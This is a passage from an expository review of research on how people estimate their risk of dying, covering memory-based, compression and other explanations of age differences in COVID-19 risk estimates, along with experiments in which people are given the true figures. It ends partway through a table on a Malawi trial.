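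The published coefficients are in standard deviations of these estimates. One standard deviation is about 122 deaths per 1,000, which gives the approximate figures in the last column.

| Difference between respondents | Coefficient | Difference in estimate, deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Had had COVID-19 | 0.441 | +54 |
| In hospital for another reason in the past year | 0.157 | +19 |
| 0.56 more health adversities (from 0 to 2) | 0.047 | +6 |
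| 0.78 more non-health adversities (from 0 to 4) | −0.039 | −5 |
| About 5,100 more COVID-19 deaths in their state | 0.059 | +7 |
| 18 years older | −0.212 | −26 |

The health adversities were a life-threatening illness and a life-threatening accident or injury. Each was associated with an estimate about 10 deaths per 1,000 higher. The non-health adversities were poverty, a dangerous job, military service, and the serious illness, injury or untimely death of a loved one. Each was associated with an estimate about 6 deaths per 1,000 lower. This fits the model if illness and injury help people imagine a COVID-19 death and the other adversities mostly interfere with imagining one.

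The division between the two groups of adversities is questionable, however. In May 2022, Bordalo and colleagues asked 1,046 Americans to rank adversities by their similarity to a severe case of COVID-19. Serious illness came first and the loss of a loved one second, ahead of accident or injury. By that ranking, losing a loved one should have raised estimates more than an accident, yet the researchers had grouped it with the non-health adversities, which lowered them. They suggest that the pandemic's death toll may have affected the ranking. Excluding the loss of a loved one shrinks the coefficient for non-health adversities from −0.039 to −0.031 (p = 0.06).

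People who had survived COVID-19 gave much higher estimates than others. Bordalo and colleagues argue that having the disease makes it easier to imagine a worse case, although someone who took their own survival as evidence should have become more optimistic. Only about 4 percent of respondents said they had had the disease, so the estimated difference is imprecise, with a plausible range from about 14 to 94 deaths per 1,000. The difference is also weak support for the model, because the model would have been compatible with lower estimates among survivors too.

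#### Competition between experiences

If memories compete, an experience should affect people's estimates less when they have other frightening things to remember. Bordalo and colleagues compared the third of their sample with the most local deaths to the third with the fewest. Among people who had not themselves had a serious illness, injury or recent hospital stay, estimates were 0.08 standard deviations higher (about 10 deaths per 1,000) in the group with the most local deaths. Among people who had, local deaths made no difference.

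The p-value for the difference in the first group is 0.09, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself. The working paper's appendix reports a broader test of whether pairs of experiences weaken each other's effects. They did in nine of ten pairs, but the result was very clear for only two, both involving the hospitalization of a family member.

Older respondents also reacted less to most experiences, as the model predicts. People aged 62 and over raised their estimates less than younger people did after a hospital stay, and lowered them less after non-health adversities. They reacted more to having had COVID-19 and to their number of health conditions, but neither difference was statistically significant. A joint test of whether the age groups reacted identically gave a p-value of 0.01 for the experiences measured in all three surveys and 0.06 for those measured only in the last two.

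Smaller reactions could have a cause other than interference. Suppose that, for whatever reason, older people give half the number that younger people with the same experiences would give. Each experience would then raise or lower their answers half as much. Older people's estimates were in fact lower and less spread out than younger people's.

Another possibility is that older people react less because they already know more. Bordalo and colleagues reply that older people were not more accurate, since the median person over 72 underestimated their own risk by 3.1 percentage points. But the tests use estimates of the risk for Americans in general. Most people put that risk far too high, so older people's lower estimates were closer to the truth.

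#### Selection and risk tolerance

People don't experience adversities at random. Someone who is comfortable with risk may be more likely to take a dangerous job and less likely to worry about a virus, so the job itself might have no effect on the estimate. Bordalo and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they give three reasons for doubting it:

- The adversities affect estimates for other people, whose risk has nothing to do with the respondent's own tolerance for it.
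- Risk tolerance would have to make people more pessimistic after illness and injury, but more optimistic after the other adversities.
- It cannot explain the results for age and for guesses about red hair, or those of the cyberattack experiment.

The first two replies are not decisive. A person who sees the world as safe may give low estimates for everyone. People also choose military service and dangerous jobs far more than they choose to become ill, so selection could lower the estimates of people with those experiences, while illness itself makes people more fearful. Given the third reply, risk tolerance is not a complete explanation, but it could still account for the result on non-health adversities.

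### The cyberattack experiment

The COVID-19 surveys could not show whether remembering an experience changes an estimate, because the researchers could not control what people remembered. So in May 2023 they ran an experiment with 3,000 participants recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. They chose a major cyberattack on the United States as another risk that few people had experienced.

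Bordalo and colleagues registered the design in advance, with four groups of about 750 people each. They asked the first group whether they had experienced identity theft or a similar data breach, the second whether they had struggled financially, and the third whether they had lost a loved one to illness. Participants who said yes answered four short questions about the experience, to bring the memory to mind. The fourth group received no prompt.

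Everyone then read a definition of a significant cyberattack, such as one that disrupts power lines, hospitals or banks. They estimated the chance that an attack would significantly affect them within five years, and how many of 1,000 people like them it would affect. The researchers combined the two answers into an index. At the end, participants said which of several bad experiences they had had and rated how similar each one was to a cyberattack, from 1 to 7.

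The main analysis included only people who correctly answered questions testing their number skills. The effects in the table are in standard deviations of the index.

| Experience | Mean similarity | Effect of being in the prompted group | Effect of the prompt on people who had had the experience | Difference between people who had and had not had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | 5.95 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
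| Financial struggle | 3.22 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Loss of a loved one | 1.95 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Reminding people of identity theft or money troubles raised their estimates of the chance of a cyberattack. This is good evidence that people don't automatically use everything they have experienced, because a reminder adds no new information about cyberattacks. The effect of money troubles is more surprising, since they are weak evidence that a cyberattack is likely.

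The evidence that similarity determines the size of the effect is more mixed. Among people who had had the experience, the prompt about financial struggle raised estimates by 0.12, barely more than the 0.10 for the prompt about a loved one, even though participants rated financial struggle as considerably more similar to a cyberattack.

Individual ratings fit the model better. Among people who saw their own experience as relatively similar to a cyberattack, all three prompts raised estimates by about 0.2. Among those who saw it as less similar, the effects of financial struggle and loss were close to zero. The effect of identity theft was no smaller in this group. Bordalo and colleagues' explanation is that people recall such a similar experience even without a prompt. However, participants rated similarity after estimating the risk, so those who had just given a high estimate may have been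 more inclined to see a similarity.

The experiment also tested interference, the part of the model that explains the age difference. Prompting people with a very similar experience should make their other experiences matter less. The estimated effect was in the predicted direction but small, and it could easily be due to chance (−0.029, p = 0.21). It was larger and statistically clear (−0.078) among people who gave high estimates of how many American cities get more than a foot of snow a year. The researchers used this question, like the earlier one about red hair, to identify people who rely heavily on experience.

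*The Psychology of Macroeconomic Expectations*, a later study by Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, extends the approach to economic forecasts. Prompting Dutch survey respondents to recall financial or health problems changed their expectations for inflation and house prices. Experiments like this support the idea that irrelevant memories affect forecasts, but they don't test whether having lived longer lowers those forecasts.

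### How well the model explains age

Bordalo and colleagues say they developed the model after the surveys, partly to explain the surprising age pattern, so its fit to that pattern is not independent evidence for it. The results on adversities are not fully independent evidence either, because they had also collected those before building the model. The cyberattack experiment is a fairer test because they designed it afterwards, but its main analysis included age only as a control variable.

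The surveys also provide little direct evidence that older people gave lower estimates because they had more experiences. If that were the reason, the age gradient should shrink once researchers account for those experiences. In the working paper, controlling for adversities and having had COVID-19 changed the age coefficient only from −0.227 to −0.212, leaving about 93 percent of the gradient.

Adversity explains little of the age difference in estimates, partly because older respondents reported barely more of it than younger ones. The correlation between age and non-health adversities was 0.09, which implies that a 75-year-old had experienced only about 0.2 more of them than a 25-year-old. At 6 deaths per 1,000 for each adversity, this would lower the older person's estimate by about 1 death per 1,000, whereas the actual difference between those ages was about 70 per 1,000. Older people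 were also slightly less likely to agree that they had experienced significant adversity.

Bordalo and colleagues could reasonably answer that six adversities are a tiny sample of what a 75-year-old remembers. But the analysis then uses age itself to measure interference, and almost anything else that changes with age could produce the same result. A better test would count the memories that come to mind when people of different ages think about the disease, and check whether those counts explain the age difference in their estimates.

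The measured experiences also explain little of the disagreement between people. Age, the red-hair guess and other characteristics account for about 12 percent of the variation in estimates, and adding the experiences raises this to about 13 percent. Some of the remaining variation is random error, which no model could explain, but most of the reasons why one person says 1 percent and another says 20 percent are unknown.

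The age pattern for familiar risks is harder to explain with the model. COVID-19 was new, so young and old had roughly the same number of COVID-19 memories, and older people's other memories could only make dying of it harder to imagine. This reasoning doesn't apply to death in general, because older people have usually known more people who died. Those memories should make death easier to imagine, yet older Americans were already more optimistic about their survival before the pandemic. Heimer and colleagues had explained this by saying that young people think about unlikely causes of death and older people about likely ones. Bordalo and colleagues reply that this cannot explain their COVID-19 results, because everyone was thinking about the same disease.

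Estimates in the Understanding America Study rose with age, which is a further problem for the model, although the model doesn't strictly rule this out. The model's main tests concern estimates for Americans in general, whereas participants in that study estimated their own risk, and older people may know that theirs is higher. Suppose Clara and David each know the correct figure for their age, 0.01 percent for her and 4.7 percent for him, instead of a general figure of 1 percent. If they rely on memory half the time, her average answer is still higher, at 6.7 percent against his 4.4. If they rely on it less than a third of the time, his is higher.

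But this change can't produce the high estimates in that study, where people aged 70 and over gave a mean estimate of 24 percent. David's answer would never exceed 4.7 percent, however much weight he gave to the statistic. To reach 24 percent, he would need many more COVID-like memories, or ones that made death much easier to imagine. The model's explanation for the falling estimates in the other survey assumes that old and young people have the same memories of COVID-19, so we would also have to explain why this was true of the older Americans in one survey but not in the other.

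## Other explanations of the age difference

Economists and psychologists had explanations for age differences in survival estimates long before Bordalo and colleagues proposed their memory model. A complete explanation must explain why young Americans greatly overstate their chance of dying soon, while older ones overstate their chance of living long. It must also explain why people's estimates of their chance of dying from COVID-19 rose with age in one 2020 American survey and fell in another.

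### Compression

Compression toward a middle value can make people too pessimistic about survival when they are younger and too optimistic when they are older, because their true chance of survival eventually falls below that value. *The Impact of Biases in Survival Beliefs on Savings Behavior* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2017) includes this effect in a model of how people save.

The model was compared with answers from the Health and Retirement Study. On average, 50-year-olds underestimated their chance of reaching 80 by about 15 percentage points, and 85-year-olds overestimated their chance of reaching 95 by about 18 points. Only strong compression would produce both errors. In the linear form, the 33-point gap between the errors equals the weight on the middle value times the difference between the two true chances. If the true chances were 50 points apart, the weight would be 0.66, so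 people would be relying more on the middle value than on their actual chances.

Compression also fits the Understanding America Study, where the estimated chance of dying from COVID-19 only doubled between people's twenties and seventies while the true risk increased several hundredfold. But under compression, people at higher risk still give higher estimates than people at lower risk, so it cannot explain why estimates fell with age in the opt-in survey, unless young people compress much more than old people do.

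Compression toward 50 percent would have to differ extremely by age to explain the results. The youngest group's mean of 8 percent implies a weight of about 0.16 on a middle value of 50 percent. With the same weight, the oldest group would have answered about 12 percent. Their mean was 3.6 percent, slightly below the benchmark, so they could not have compressed their answers toward 50 percent at all. But the available evidence on older Americans suggests that compression gets stronger as they age.

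### The causes people think of

Young and old people may think of different causes of death. Heimer and colleagues suggest that the young think of rare, vivid events such as plane crashes, and overestimate how often they happen. Older people think of ageing and illness, which are harder to picture, and so underestimate how dangerous these are.

To test this, the researchers asked respondents to rate from 1 to 100 how much weight they gave each of nine causes when judging their own survival. Three were natural ageing, medical conditions and diet. The other six, which the researchers called unnatural, included traffic accidents, violence, natural disasters and freak events.

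The weights changed slightly with age, in the expected direction. Natural ageing made up about 24 percent of the total weight on average, and its share was 4.8 percentage points higher among 78-year-olds than among 28-year-olds. The share for unnatural causes fell steadily with age. People who were more optimistic about their survival also put less weight on all six unnatural causes. For example, when optimism was one standard deviation higher, the share for freak events was about 6 percent instead of about 7.

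Heimer and colleagues also asked how many Americans die each year in plane crashes and how many are struck by lightning. They describe the two death tolls as roughly equal but consider plane crashes easier to visualize. Each standard deviation increase in optimism was associated with estimates about 9 percent lower for plane crashes, but not with lower estimates for lightning. This supports the idea that vivid causes matter, but the effect is small compared with 50-fold errors.

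It is also unclear whether thinking of accidents makes people pessimistic or the reverse. A healthy 28-year-old who expects to die soon, for whatever reason, can hardly expect to die of old age, and so may think of accidents instead.

Young people are also largely right to think of accidents. Heimer and colleagues point out that unnatural causes account for only about a twentieth of American deaths, but most Americans who die are old. Among women aged 20 who have never smoked, accidents cause about half of the deaths over the next ten years. If accidents make up half of a young person's risk and the person judges the other half correctly, he or she would have to overestimate the risk of accidents about 99-fold to overestimate the total 50-fold. The Oregon students of the 1970s underestimated the national number of accidental deaths, putting it at about 87,000 a year when the true figure was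 roughly 113,000.

Bordalo and colleagues pointed out that this explanation cannot account for age differences in estimates for a single disease such as COVID-19. It might help explain why older people in the opt-in survey also gave lower estimates of the chance of dying from other causes within five years.

### Knowing the risks of one's own age

The Oregon students estimated deaths among all Americans, most of whom die at much older ages than the students were. Benjamin and Dougan (1997), in *Individuals' Estimates of the Risks of Death*, argued that the students' errors reflected a lack of information and not a bias in how people judge risk. Learning about risks takes effort, so people learn mainly about those they face themselves, and a 20-year-old has little reason to find out how many people die of strokes.

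Benjamin and Dougan reanalysed the Oregon data, taking into account death rates in the students' own age group, and could no longer reject the hypothesis that the estimates were unbiased. They thought the same principle explained why workers seem to judge the hazards of their own jobs fairly well. But failing to reject a hypothesis does not confirm it, especially with only about 40 causes of death and widely scattered estimates.

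Benjamin, Dougan and Buschena (2001) tested the idea with new data in a second paper of the same name. They asked 50 students to estimate how many Americans died of each cause, then how many people their own age did. The students' estimates for their own age group were much more accurate. They judged the common causes about right and slightly overestimated the rarest. The researchers said the remaining error arose because nobody can give an answer below zero.

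#### A problem with the order of the questions

Armantier (2006), in *Estimates of Own Lethal Risks and Anchoring Effects*, suspected that students' estimates of deaths in the whole country had influenced their later estimates for their own age group. Suppose a disease kills 5,000 people of a student's age, and the student would normally guess 3,000. A student who has just written 100,000 for the whole country starts from that number and adjusts downward, but stops before reaching 3,000, perhaps at 4,500. The student then seems to know the risk quite well.

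Armantier divided 210 undergraduates in New York State into six groups of 35. Three groups each completed one survey, about either the whole population, their own age group or people aged 40 to 44. The other three completed two surveys in different orders. The most accurate student in each group won $50.

For each survey, Armantier fitted a line relating the students' estimates of deaths to the actual numbers. If every estimate were correct, the line would start at zero and have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.20 for students who considered only their own age group and 0.85 for those who had first estimated deaths in the whole population.

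| Actual deaths in own age group | Estimate from the line, own age group only | Estimate from the line, after the national survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 21 | about 38 |
| 5,000 | about 1,000 | about 4,300 |

The students were just as inaccurate about their own age group when they considered it before the whole population. Students who estimated deaths at ages 40 to 44 after the national survey seemed almost as accurate as those who estimated deaths in their own age group after it. Undergraduates have no special knowledge of the risks of people in their forties, so the order of the questions better explains the 2001 result.

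The results partly supported the original idea. Students agreed more with one another about their own age group than about other groups, and they ranked its causes of death somewhat more accurately. They may therefore know which dangers are most serious at their age without knowing how many people die of them.

#### Do older people know more?

If people mainly learn about the risks they face, middle-aged and older people should be better at estimating national death tolls, because they are closer in age to most of those who die. Hakes and Viscusi (2004) tested this in *Dead Reckoning* with a survey of 493 adults in Phoenix, Arizona, whose average age was 44. They told respondents that 47,000 Americans had died in car accidents in 1990 and asked them to estimate the death tolls for 23 other causes and categories.

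Middle-aged respondents distinguished large death tolls from small ones better than the young did. In an earlier version of the paper, Hakes and Viscusi (2003) wrote that this ability peaked between the ages of 50 and 60, although judging from the published coefficients, it seems to have peaked in the forties. They thought people learn from experience, but that declining mental ability or the different risks of old age eventually outweigh the benefit. They also suggested that older people may give death tolls that are too low because they underestimate the current US population.

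Age had a modest effect. Based on the published coefficients, a 45-year-old would estimate roughly 50 percent more heart disease deaths than a 25-year-old. But the typical estimate in the whole sample was about 42,000, while the true figure was 720,000. Education made a larger difference, with typical estimates of about 83,000 among college graduates and 28,000 among everyone else.

In this survey, estimates of deaths from rare causes in the whole country did not differ significantly by age. This is some evidence against the explanation that young people overstate their own risk because they give higher numbers than older people for anything rare.

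#### People's estimates of their own risk

Andersson (2011), in *Perception of Own Death Risk*, compared people's estimates of their own risk with death rates for their age and sex. In a 2006 Swedish postal survey, 920 people learned that the average yearly risk of dying in a car crash was 7 in 100,000, then estimated their own risk per 100,000.

Typical answers were too low among men of every age and too high among women in every age group except the youngest. When Andersson combined the sexes, only people aged 45 to 54, who had the lowest true risk, overestimated it. Respondents therefore stayed too close to the average they had been given, which looks more like compression than detailed knowledge of their own age group. Young people do not always exaggerate their risk. Young adults did not do so in this study, and Andersson describes an earlier Swedish study in which all groups underestimated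 their risk of dying from any cause.

Knowing the population's risk may even help people judge their own. In Dutch data from the 1990s, Kutlu Koc (2017) found that people who knew more about average life expectancy predicted their own remaining life more accurately. This fits poorly with the view that people know their own risk but not the population's.

The larger problem with Benjamin and Dougan's argument is that it predicts accurate estimates at every age. If 25-year-olds knew the risks of people their age, they would not have put their chance of dying from COVID-19 hundreds of times too high. American teenagers and young adults made similar kinds of errors about their chance of dying from any cause, so the errors were not limited to a new disease that people had had little time to learn about.

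### Emotion in later life

According to socioemotional selectivity theory, associated with psychologist Laura Carstensen, older people care more about feeling well in the present because they expect to have less time left. They may therefore pay more attention to pleasant things and choose less stressful activities. If this affects how they judge danger, they should estimate lower chances of most bad events than young people do.

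Bruine de Bruin examined this using the March 2020 Understanding America Study, in which people estimated five risks related to the coronavirus. The adjusted figures in the table control for sex, education, employment, income and several other characteristics. Negative numbers mean older people gave lower estimates.

| Risk | Correlation with age | Adjusted relationship with age |
|---|---|---|
| Running out of money within three months | −0.20 | −0.15 |
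| Catching the virus within three months | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Going into quarantine within three months | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| Losing one's job within three months | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Dying if infected | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Older people also reported less anxiety and depression. Bruine de Bruin notes that older adults were also less distressed than younger adults after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and less afraid of further attacks. The results for money, infection and quarantine fit the theory, but older people may also have judged these risks realistically. Many retired people have a steady pension and don't have to meet colleagues or customers. Adjusting for employment accounts for only part of this, because employment status doesn't measure savings or social contacts.

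If a more positive mood explained the lower estimates, the age difference should shrink once researchers account for mood. Bruine de Bruin also adjusted for whether people had been diagnosed with depression before the pandemic. Age's correlation with the stated risk of infection weakened only from −0.11 to −0.09, and its correlation with the stated risk of dying stayed at 0.17. A past diagnosis is a crude measure of current mood, so this test could easily miss part of the effect.

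People's estimates of their chance of dying are harder to reconcile with the theory. The estimates rose with age much less steeply than the true risk does. A positive outlook could have held down older people's answers, but compression would also produce a gentle rise. People aged 70 and over also still put their risk at about five times the benchmark.

An explanation based on emotion fits the opt-in survey better, because older people there gave lower estimates of catching the virus and dying from it, for themselves and for others. But it is unclear why a positive outlook would lower estimates of death in one survey and leave them so high in the other. Under a competing theory, the strength and vulnerability model, older people cope less well with severe or prolonged stress. Together, the two theories could explain either low or high estimates among older people, unless researchers decide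 in advance whether a pandemic counts as severe or prolonged stress.

A positive outlook among older people would explain why their estimates are lower, but not why young people's estimates are wrong by a factor of hundreds.

### Healthy survivors and cognitive decline

People who reach old age are, on average, healthier than those of the same generation who died earlier. Heimer and colleagues suggest that this makes older people too confident that they will survive. A healthy 78-year-old has outlived many less healthy friends and may therefore underestimate their own chance of dying soon.

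Survivors' better health does not by itself justify such optimism, because the life table already accounts for it. Suppose 40 of 100 people born in the same year have died by the age of 78, most of them less healthy than the rest. The 60 survivors are healthier than the original 100 were, but the life table's death rate at 78 is based only on people who reached 78. Survivors will be too optimistic only if they forget that the other 78-year-olds are survivors too.

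Survey respondents could still be healthier than others of their age. To account for this, Grevenbrock, Groneck and colleagues (2018), in *Cognition, Optimism and the Formation of Age-Dependent Survival Beliefs*, estimated the chance of survival of each participant aged 65 and over in the Health and Retirement Study. They based the estimates on deaths among the study's participants and on each person's age, social and economic position, health behaviour and other characteristics. Compared with these estimates, 65-year-olds still underestimated their chance of survival by about 10 percentage points on average, and 85-year-olds overestimated theirs by about 15. Respondents' unusually good health therefore does not explain most of the optimism in old age.

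#### What changes after 65

Grevenbrock and colleagues then tested whether changes in personality or mental ability could explain the errors. They measured optimism and pessimism by how strongly people agreed with statements such as "In uncertain times I usually expect the best". They measured cognitive weakness on a scale from 0 to 35, using tests that included recalling a list of words and counting backwards.

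Older participants were slightly less optimistic and more pessimistic than younger ones, the opposite of what we would expect if growing optimism explained their high survival estimates. Average cognitive weakness rose from 11.8 at age 65 to 17.9 at age 89.

To link these measures to the estimates, the researchers used a curve that compresses probabilities:

stated survival = exp(−θ × (−ln p)^ξ),

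where p is the true chance of survival and ln is the natural logarithm. If θ and ξ are both 1, the answer is exactly right. A smaller ξ makes the curve flatter, so that answers respond less to the true chance. A larger θ lowers every answer between 0 and 100 percent. The researchers let ξ depend on cognitive weakness and θ on optimism and pessimism.

The next table gives the approximate contribution of each factor to the error in people's survival estimates, in percentage points.

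| Factor | At age 65 | At age 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression common to everyone | −10 | +7 |
| Cognitive weakness | −5 | +5 |
| Optimism | +10 | +10 |
| Pessimism | −5 | −5 |

Optimism and pessimism affected the answers about equally at both ages, so they cannot explain the change from underestimation to overestimation. Compression and cognitive weakness account for that change. Optimistic people were not significantly more likely to survive, which suggests that their higher answers did not reflect private knowledge of good health.

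Cognitive decline contributes less than the table might suggest. Leaving optimism and pessimism aside, the common compression alone would lead someone with a true 10 percent chance of survival to answer about 20 percent. Adding the average cognitive weakness of a 65-year-old would raise the answer to 24 percent, and that of an 89-year-old to 27 percent. So at this low chance of survival, about two-thirds of the effect of cognitive weakness at age 89 is already present at 65.

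Other research supports the link between mental ability and accuracy. Bago d'Uva, Erdogan-Ciftci and colleagues (2015) used eight rounds of the same American study and found that survival estimates predicted deaths less accurately for people with less education or weaker cognitive ability.

#### Applying the curve to younger people

Grevenbrock and colleagues based their curve only on the answers of people aged 65 and over, not young adults. As a rough check, it can be applied to a 25-year-old's chance of dying within one year, using average scores for optimism and pessimism and a 65-year-old's average cognitive weakness. The curve predicts that a 25-year-old whose true chance is 0.094 percent would answer about 5.5 percent, close to the roughly 6 percent that Heimer and colleagues' results imply for people in their late twenties.

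The same curve does not fit older men's answers. It predicts that a 68-year-old man with a 2 percent chance of dying within a year will estimate about 17 percent, but Heimer and colleagues found that men of this age were about right. Young people's errors are therefore what one would expect from ordinary compression. It is harder to explain why older people don't make the same error about the next year, especially since cognitive decline should make their answers worse.

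Cognitive decline cannot explain the low COVID-19 estimates in the opt-in survey either. If it had pulled older people's answers more strongly toward the middle of the scale, those answers would have been above their true risk of about 5 percent.

### Careless answers

Young people could also seem more pessimistic because more of them answer carelessly, which is a particular concern in opt-in panels. If careless respondents pick numbers from 0 to 100 percent at random, their average answer is 50 percent.

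The table shows the share of careless respondents that would produce each group's mean answer if everyone else gave exactly the benchmark.

| Group and question | Mean answer | Benchmark | Careless share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in survey, 18 to 30, COVID-19 | 8% | 0.01% | 16% |
| Opt-in survey, 69 and over, COVID-19 | 3.6% | 4.7% | None |
| Heimer's survey, men of 28, next five years | 7.2% | 0.6% | 13% |
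| Understanding America, twenties, COVID-19 | 12% | 0.01% | 24% |
| Understanding America, 70 and over, COVID-19 | 24% | 4.7% | 43% |

It seems possible that 13 to 16 percent of young volunteers answered carelessly. That would also explain why young people's answers in Heimer and colleagues' survey barely depended on the length of the period. If 13 percent of 28-year-olds answered at random and the rest were exactly right, the mean answer would be about 6.6 percent for one year and 7 percent for five, close to the means in the survey.

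Careless answers from a minority cannot explain why the young group's median in the opt-in survey was also far too high, though.

Careless answers could still explain much of the age difference in the same survey. Suppose careful respondents gave the median answer for their age group, which was 2 percent for the young and 1 percent for the old. To produce the means of 8 and 3.6 percent, about 12.5 percent of the young and 5 percent of the old must have answered carelessly. If only 5 percent of the young had done so, their mean would have been about 4.5 percent, and most of the age difference would have disappeared. This is probably the most that carelessness could explain, because the calculation counts every unusually high answer as careless, and some came from people who were ill or afraid.

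Both research teams tried to exclude careless people. The COVID-19 survey included practice questions, and Heimer and colleagues had the survey company remove people who typed gibberish or took less than five minutes or more than thirty. The company's checks would not have caught someone who moved the slider at random for six minutes. But the remaining answers were not all random. People who lived where natural disasters had killed more residents gave natural disasters more weight when judging their own survival, but gave no more weight to the other causes.

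Carelessness is a poor explanation for results from better samples. It would have to affect almost a quarter of people in their twenties in the Understanding America Study, and an even larger share of those over 70. It also does not explain older people's optimism about living another ten years.

Researchers could measure the problem by asking a question that all attentive people answer the same way, then comparing how often each age group gets it wrong. Failures on the practice questions in the COVID-19 survey could have been used for this, but the researchers never received the figures.

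### How the explanations fit the findings

Compression is the only explanation that accounts for young people's large errors, older people's optimism about long-term survival and the slight rise of COVID-19 estimates with age in the Understanding America Study. It does not explain the results of the opt-in survey, which the memory model fits best and which emotion and careless answers may each partly explain. None of the explanations fits both surveys without further assumptions.

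| Explanation | Young people greatly overstate small risks | Older people overstate long-term survival | COVID-19 estimates rise slightly with age (Understanding America) | COVID-19 estimates fall with age (opt-in survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Causes that come to mind | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Knowledge of one's own age group | No | No | Direction only | No |
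| Emotion in later life | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Better health of survivors | No | Slightly | No | No |
| Cognitive decline | No | Partly | Possibly | No |
| Careless answers by the young | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Memory model | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |

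## What changes when people are told the true figure

People may misjudge their risk because they don't know the statistics, and this is the easiest explanation to test. Researchers can tell a randomly chosen group the true figure and compare its estimates with those of people who weren't told. If not knowing the figure were the only cause, most of the error should disappear in the group that was told.

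### Survival figures from the life table

Heimer and colleagues surveyed Americans aged 28 to 78 and gave about half of the respondents the life-table chance of survival and the life expectancy for a man or woman of about their age. On average, these respondents put their own chance of survival 0.41 percentage points lower than the others did. The standard error was 0.59, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

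This result is an average over all ages, so it is weaker evidence against ignorance as the explanation than it looks. Accurate figures should raise young people's survival estimates and lower old people's. If the young had raised theirs by 5 points and an equal number of old people had lowered theirs by 5, the average effect would have been zero, even though everyone had become more accurate. Heimer and colleagues point out that the age pattern in the errors remains when they control for who received the figures, but random assignment makes that likely whatever effect the figures had at each age. To test the explanation, researchers would have to calculate the effect separately for young and old.

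People who received the figures did, however, expect to die 1.29 years earlier than those who received none, a statistically significant difference. Most respondents were 58 or younger, and people of those ages already expected to die too early, so the information may have made many of their estimates less accurate. The order of the questions may also explain the difference, because people who received figures gave their expected age at death before their chances of survival, while the others answered in the opposite order.

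### Death rates from COVID-19

Abel, Byker and Carpenter (2020), in *Socially Optimal Mistakes?*, tried to correct people's estimates of the risk from COVID-19. In March 2020 they recruited 928 Americans, with an average age of 37.5, through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants estimated how many of 1,000 infected people their own age would die, then did the same for six age groups. As in the surveys by Bordalo's team, younger people gave higher estimates for every age group.

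The researchers then randomly divided the participants into four groups. A control group saw no figures. Another group saw the death rate for their own age group, which was 0.2 percent for people under 40. The other two groups also saw the rate for older people, which was 14.8 percent for those over 80. One of these two groups first named an older person they felt close to.

These figures came from early Chinese data, and the one for young adults, 0.2 percent, was probably too high. It is about 20 times the infection fatality rate that the Levin formula gives for a 25-year-old, so a young person who fully accepted the correction would still have overestimated the risk considerably.

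Abel and colleagues measured how far estimates moved in a separate experiment with 193 people in May. Some saw the figures before giving their estimates and others saw them afterwards. Those who had first seen only the rate for their own age put the death rate for people under 40 at just under 2 percent on average, compared with 4 percent among those who had not yet seen any figures.

After people were shown the figure of 0.2 percent, their average estimate fell from 4 percent to about 2 percent. This removed about half of the error in percentage points, but the estimate was still about 10 times the figure shown. The average doesn't show how individuals reacted. Everyone may have moved part of the way, or about half may have adopted 0.2 percent while the rest stayed at 4 percent.

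A correction of this size could remove the tendency of younger people to give higher estimates in the opt-in survey by Bordalo's team. If everyone had moved halfway to the benchmark for their age, the youngest group's mean would have fallen from 8 to 4 percent, and the oldest group's risen from 3.6 to about 4.2 percent. But this assumes that old people react to figures as young people do, and most of the participants in May were in their twenties and thirties.

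#### Effects on behaviour

In the March experiment, the researchers offered participants two videos, one about protecting themselves and one about protecting older people, and secretly recorded who finished them. About 45 percent finished the video about protecting themselves, whatever figures they had seen. People who had learned only the risk for their own age were 9 percentage points less likely than the control group to finish the video about protecting older people, or 28 percent less likely in relative terms. Those who had also seen the risk for older people finished it as often as the control group.

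In the experiment in May, people who saw only the low rate for their own age also lowered their estimates for the elderly, and the median estimate for the elderly was already too low. Correcting people's estimates for their own age can therefore make their estimates for the elderly less accurate.

Participants could also give up to 50 cents of their pay to an emergency fund for the pandemic. Learning their own risk made no difference to donations. Learning the risk for older people as well raised the share who gave by 6.6 percentage points, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.089). But those who saw the figures for older people said they were less likely to cancel a dinner party because of the virus.

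### Infectiousness and fatalism

People who think a disease is more dangerous don't always take more care. *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 3,610 online volunteers in the United States and Britain in late March 2020. The experiment concerned how infectious the virus was, so it is only indirect evidence about how people estimate their chance of dying. On average, participants thought one infected person would infect 28 others, while expert estimates ranged from one to six.

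The researchers told one group that studies put the number at two and another that studies put it at five. Both statements were true, because studies disagreed. Afterwards, the most common answer was two in the first group and five in the second, but many people ignored or misunderstood the message. In one group 46 percent still gave a number above six, as did 61 percent in the other.

Participants then said how likely they were to take precautions. For each additional person they thought someone with the disease would infect, they were 0.5 percentage points less likely to say they would avoid meeting people at high risk, and 0.26 points less likely to say they would wash their hands frequently. Telling participants that the figure was two lowered their average estimate by about eight people, compared with a control group that saw no figure. At 0.5 points per person, that drop would make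 them about 4 points more likely to say they would avoid meeting people at high risk.

Akesson and colleagues call this fatalism and explain it by the benefit people expect from precautions. Someone who thinks the virus is so infectious that precautions would only cut their chance of infection from 95 to 90 percent has much less reason to take them than someone who expects a cut from 40 to 10 percent. The researchers measured intentions rather than behavior, though, and they assumed in their calculation that the two messages affected intentions only by changing beliefs about infectiousness.

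### A trial in Malawi

Ciancio and colleagues followed people for much longer in a trial of 1,481 adults aged 45 and over in rural Malawi. At the start of the trial, in 2017, participants estimated their chance of living another five years at 67 percent on average. The life table figures were 90 percent at age 55 and 85 percent at age 60.

The researchers chose whole villages at random to receive the information, so that neighbours would not pass it on to the control group. In the chosen villages, each participant watched three short videos in which local actors explained that people now lived longer, partly because of HIV treatment and better food. An interviewer then showed them a picture of how many out of ten people of their age and sex would still be alive after five and ten years.

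The table gives the effect on stated five-year survival compared with the control group, in percentage points.

| Whose survival | Time since the information | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person of the same age and sex | About a year | +4.3 | 1.1 |
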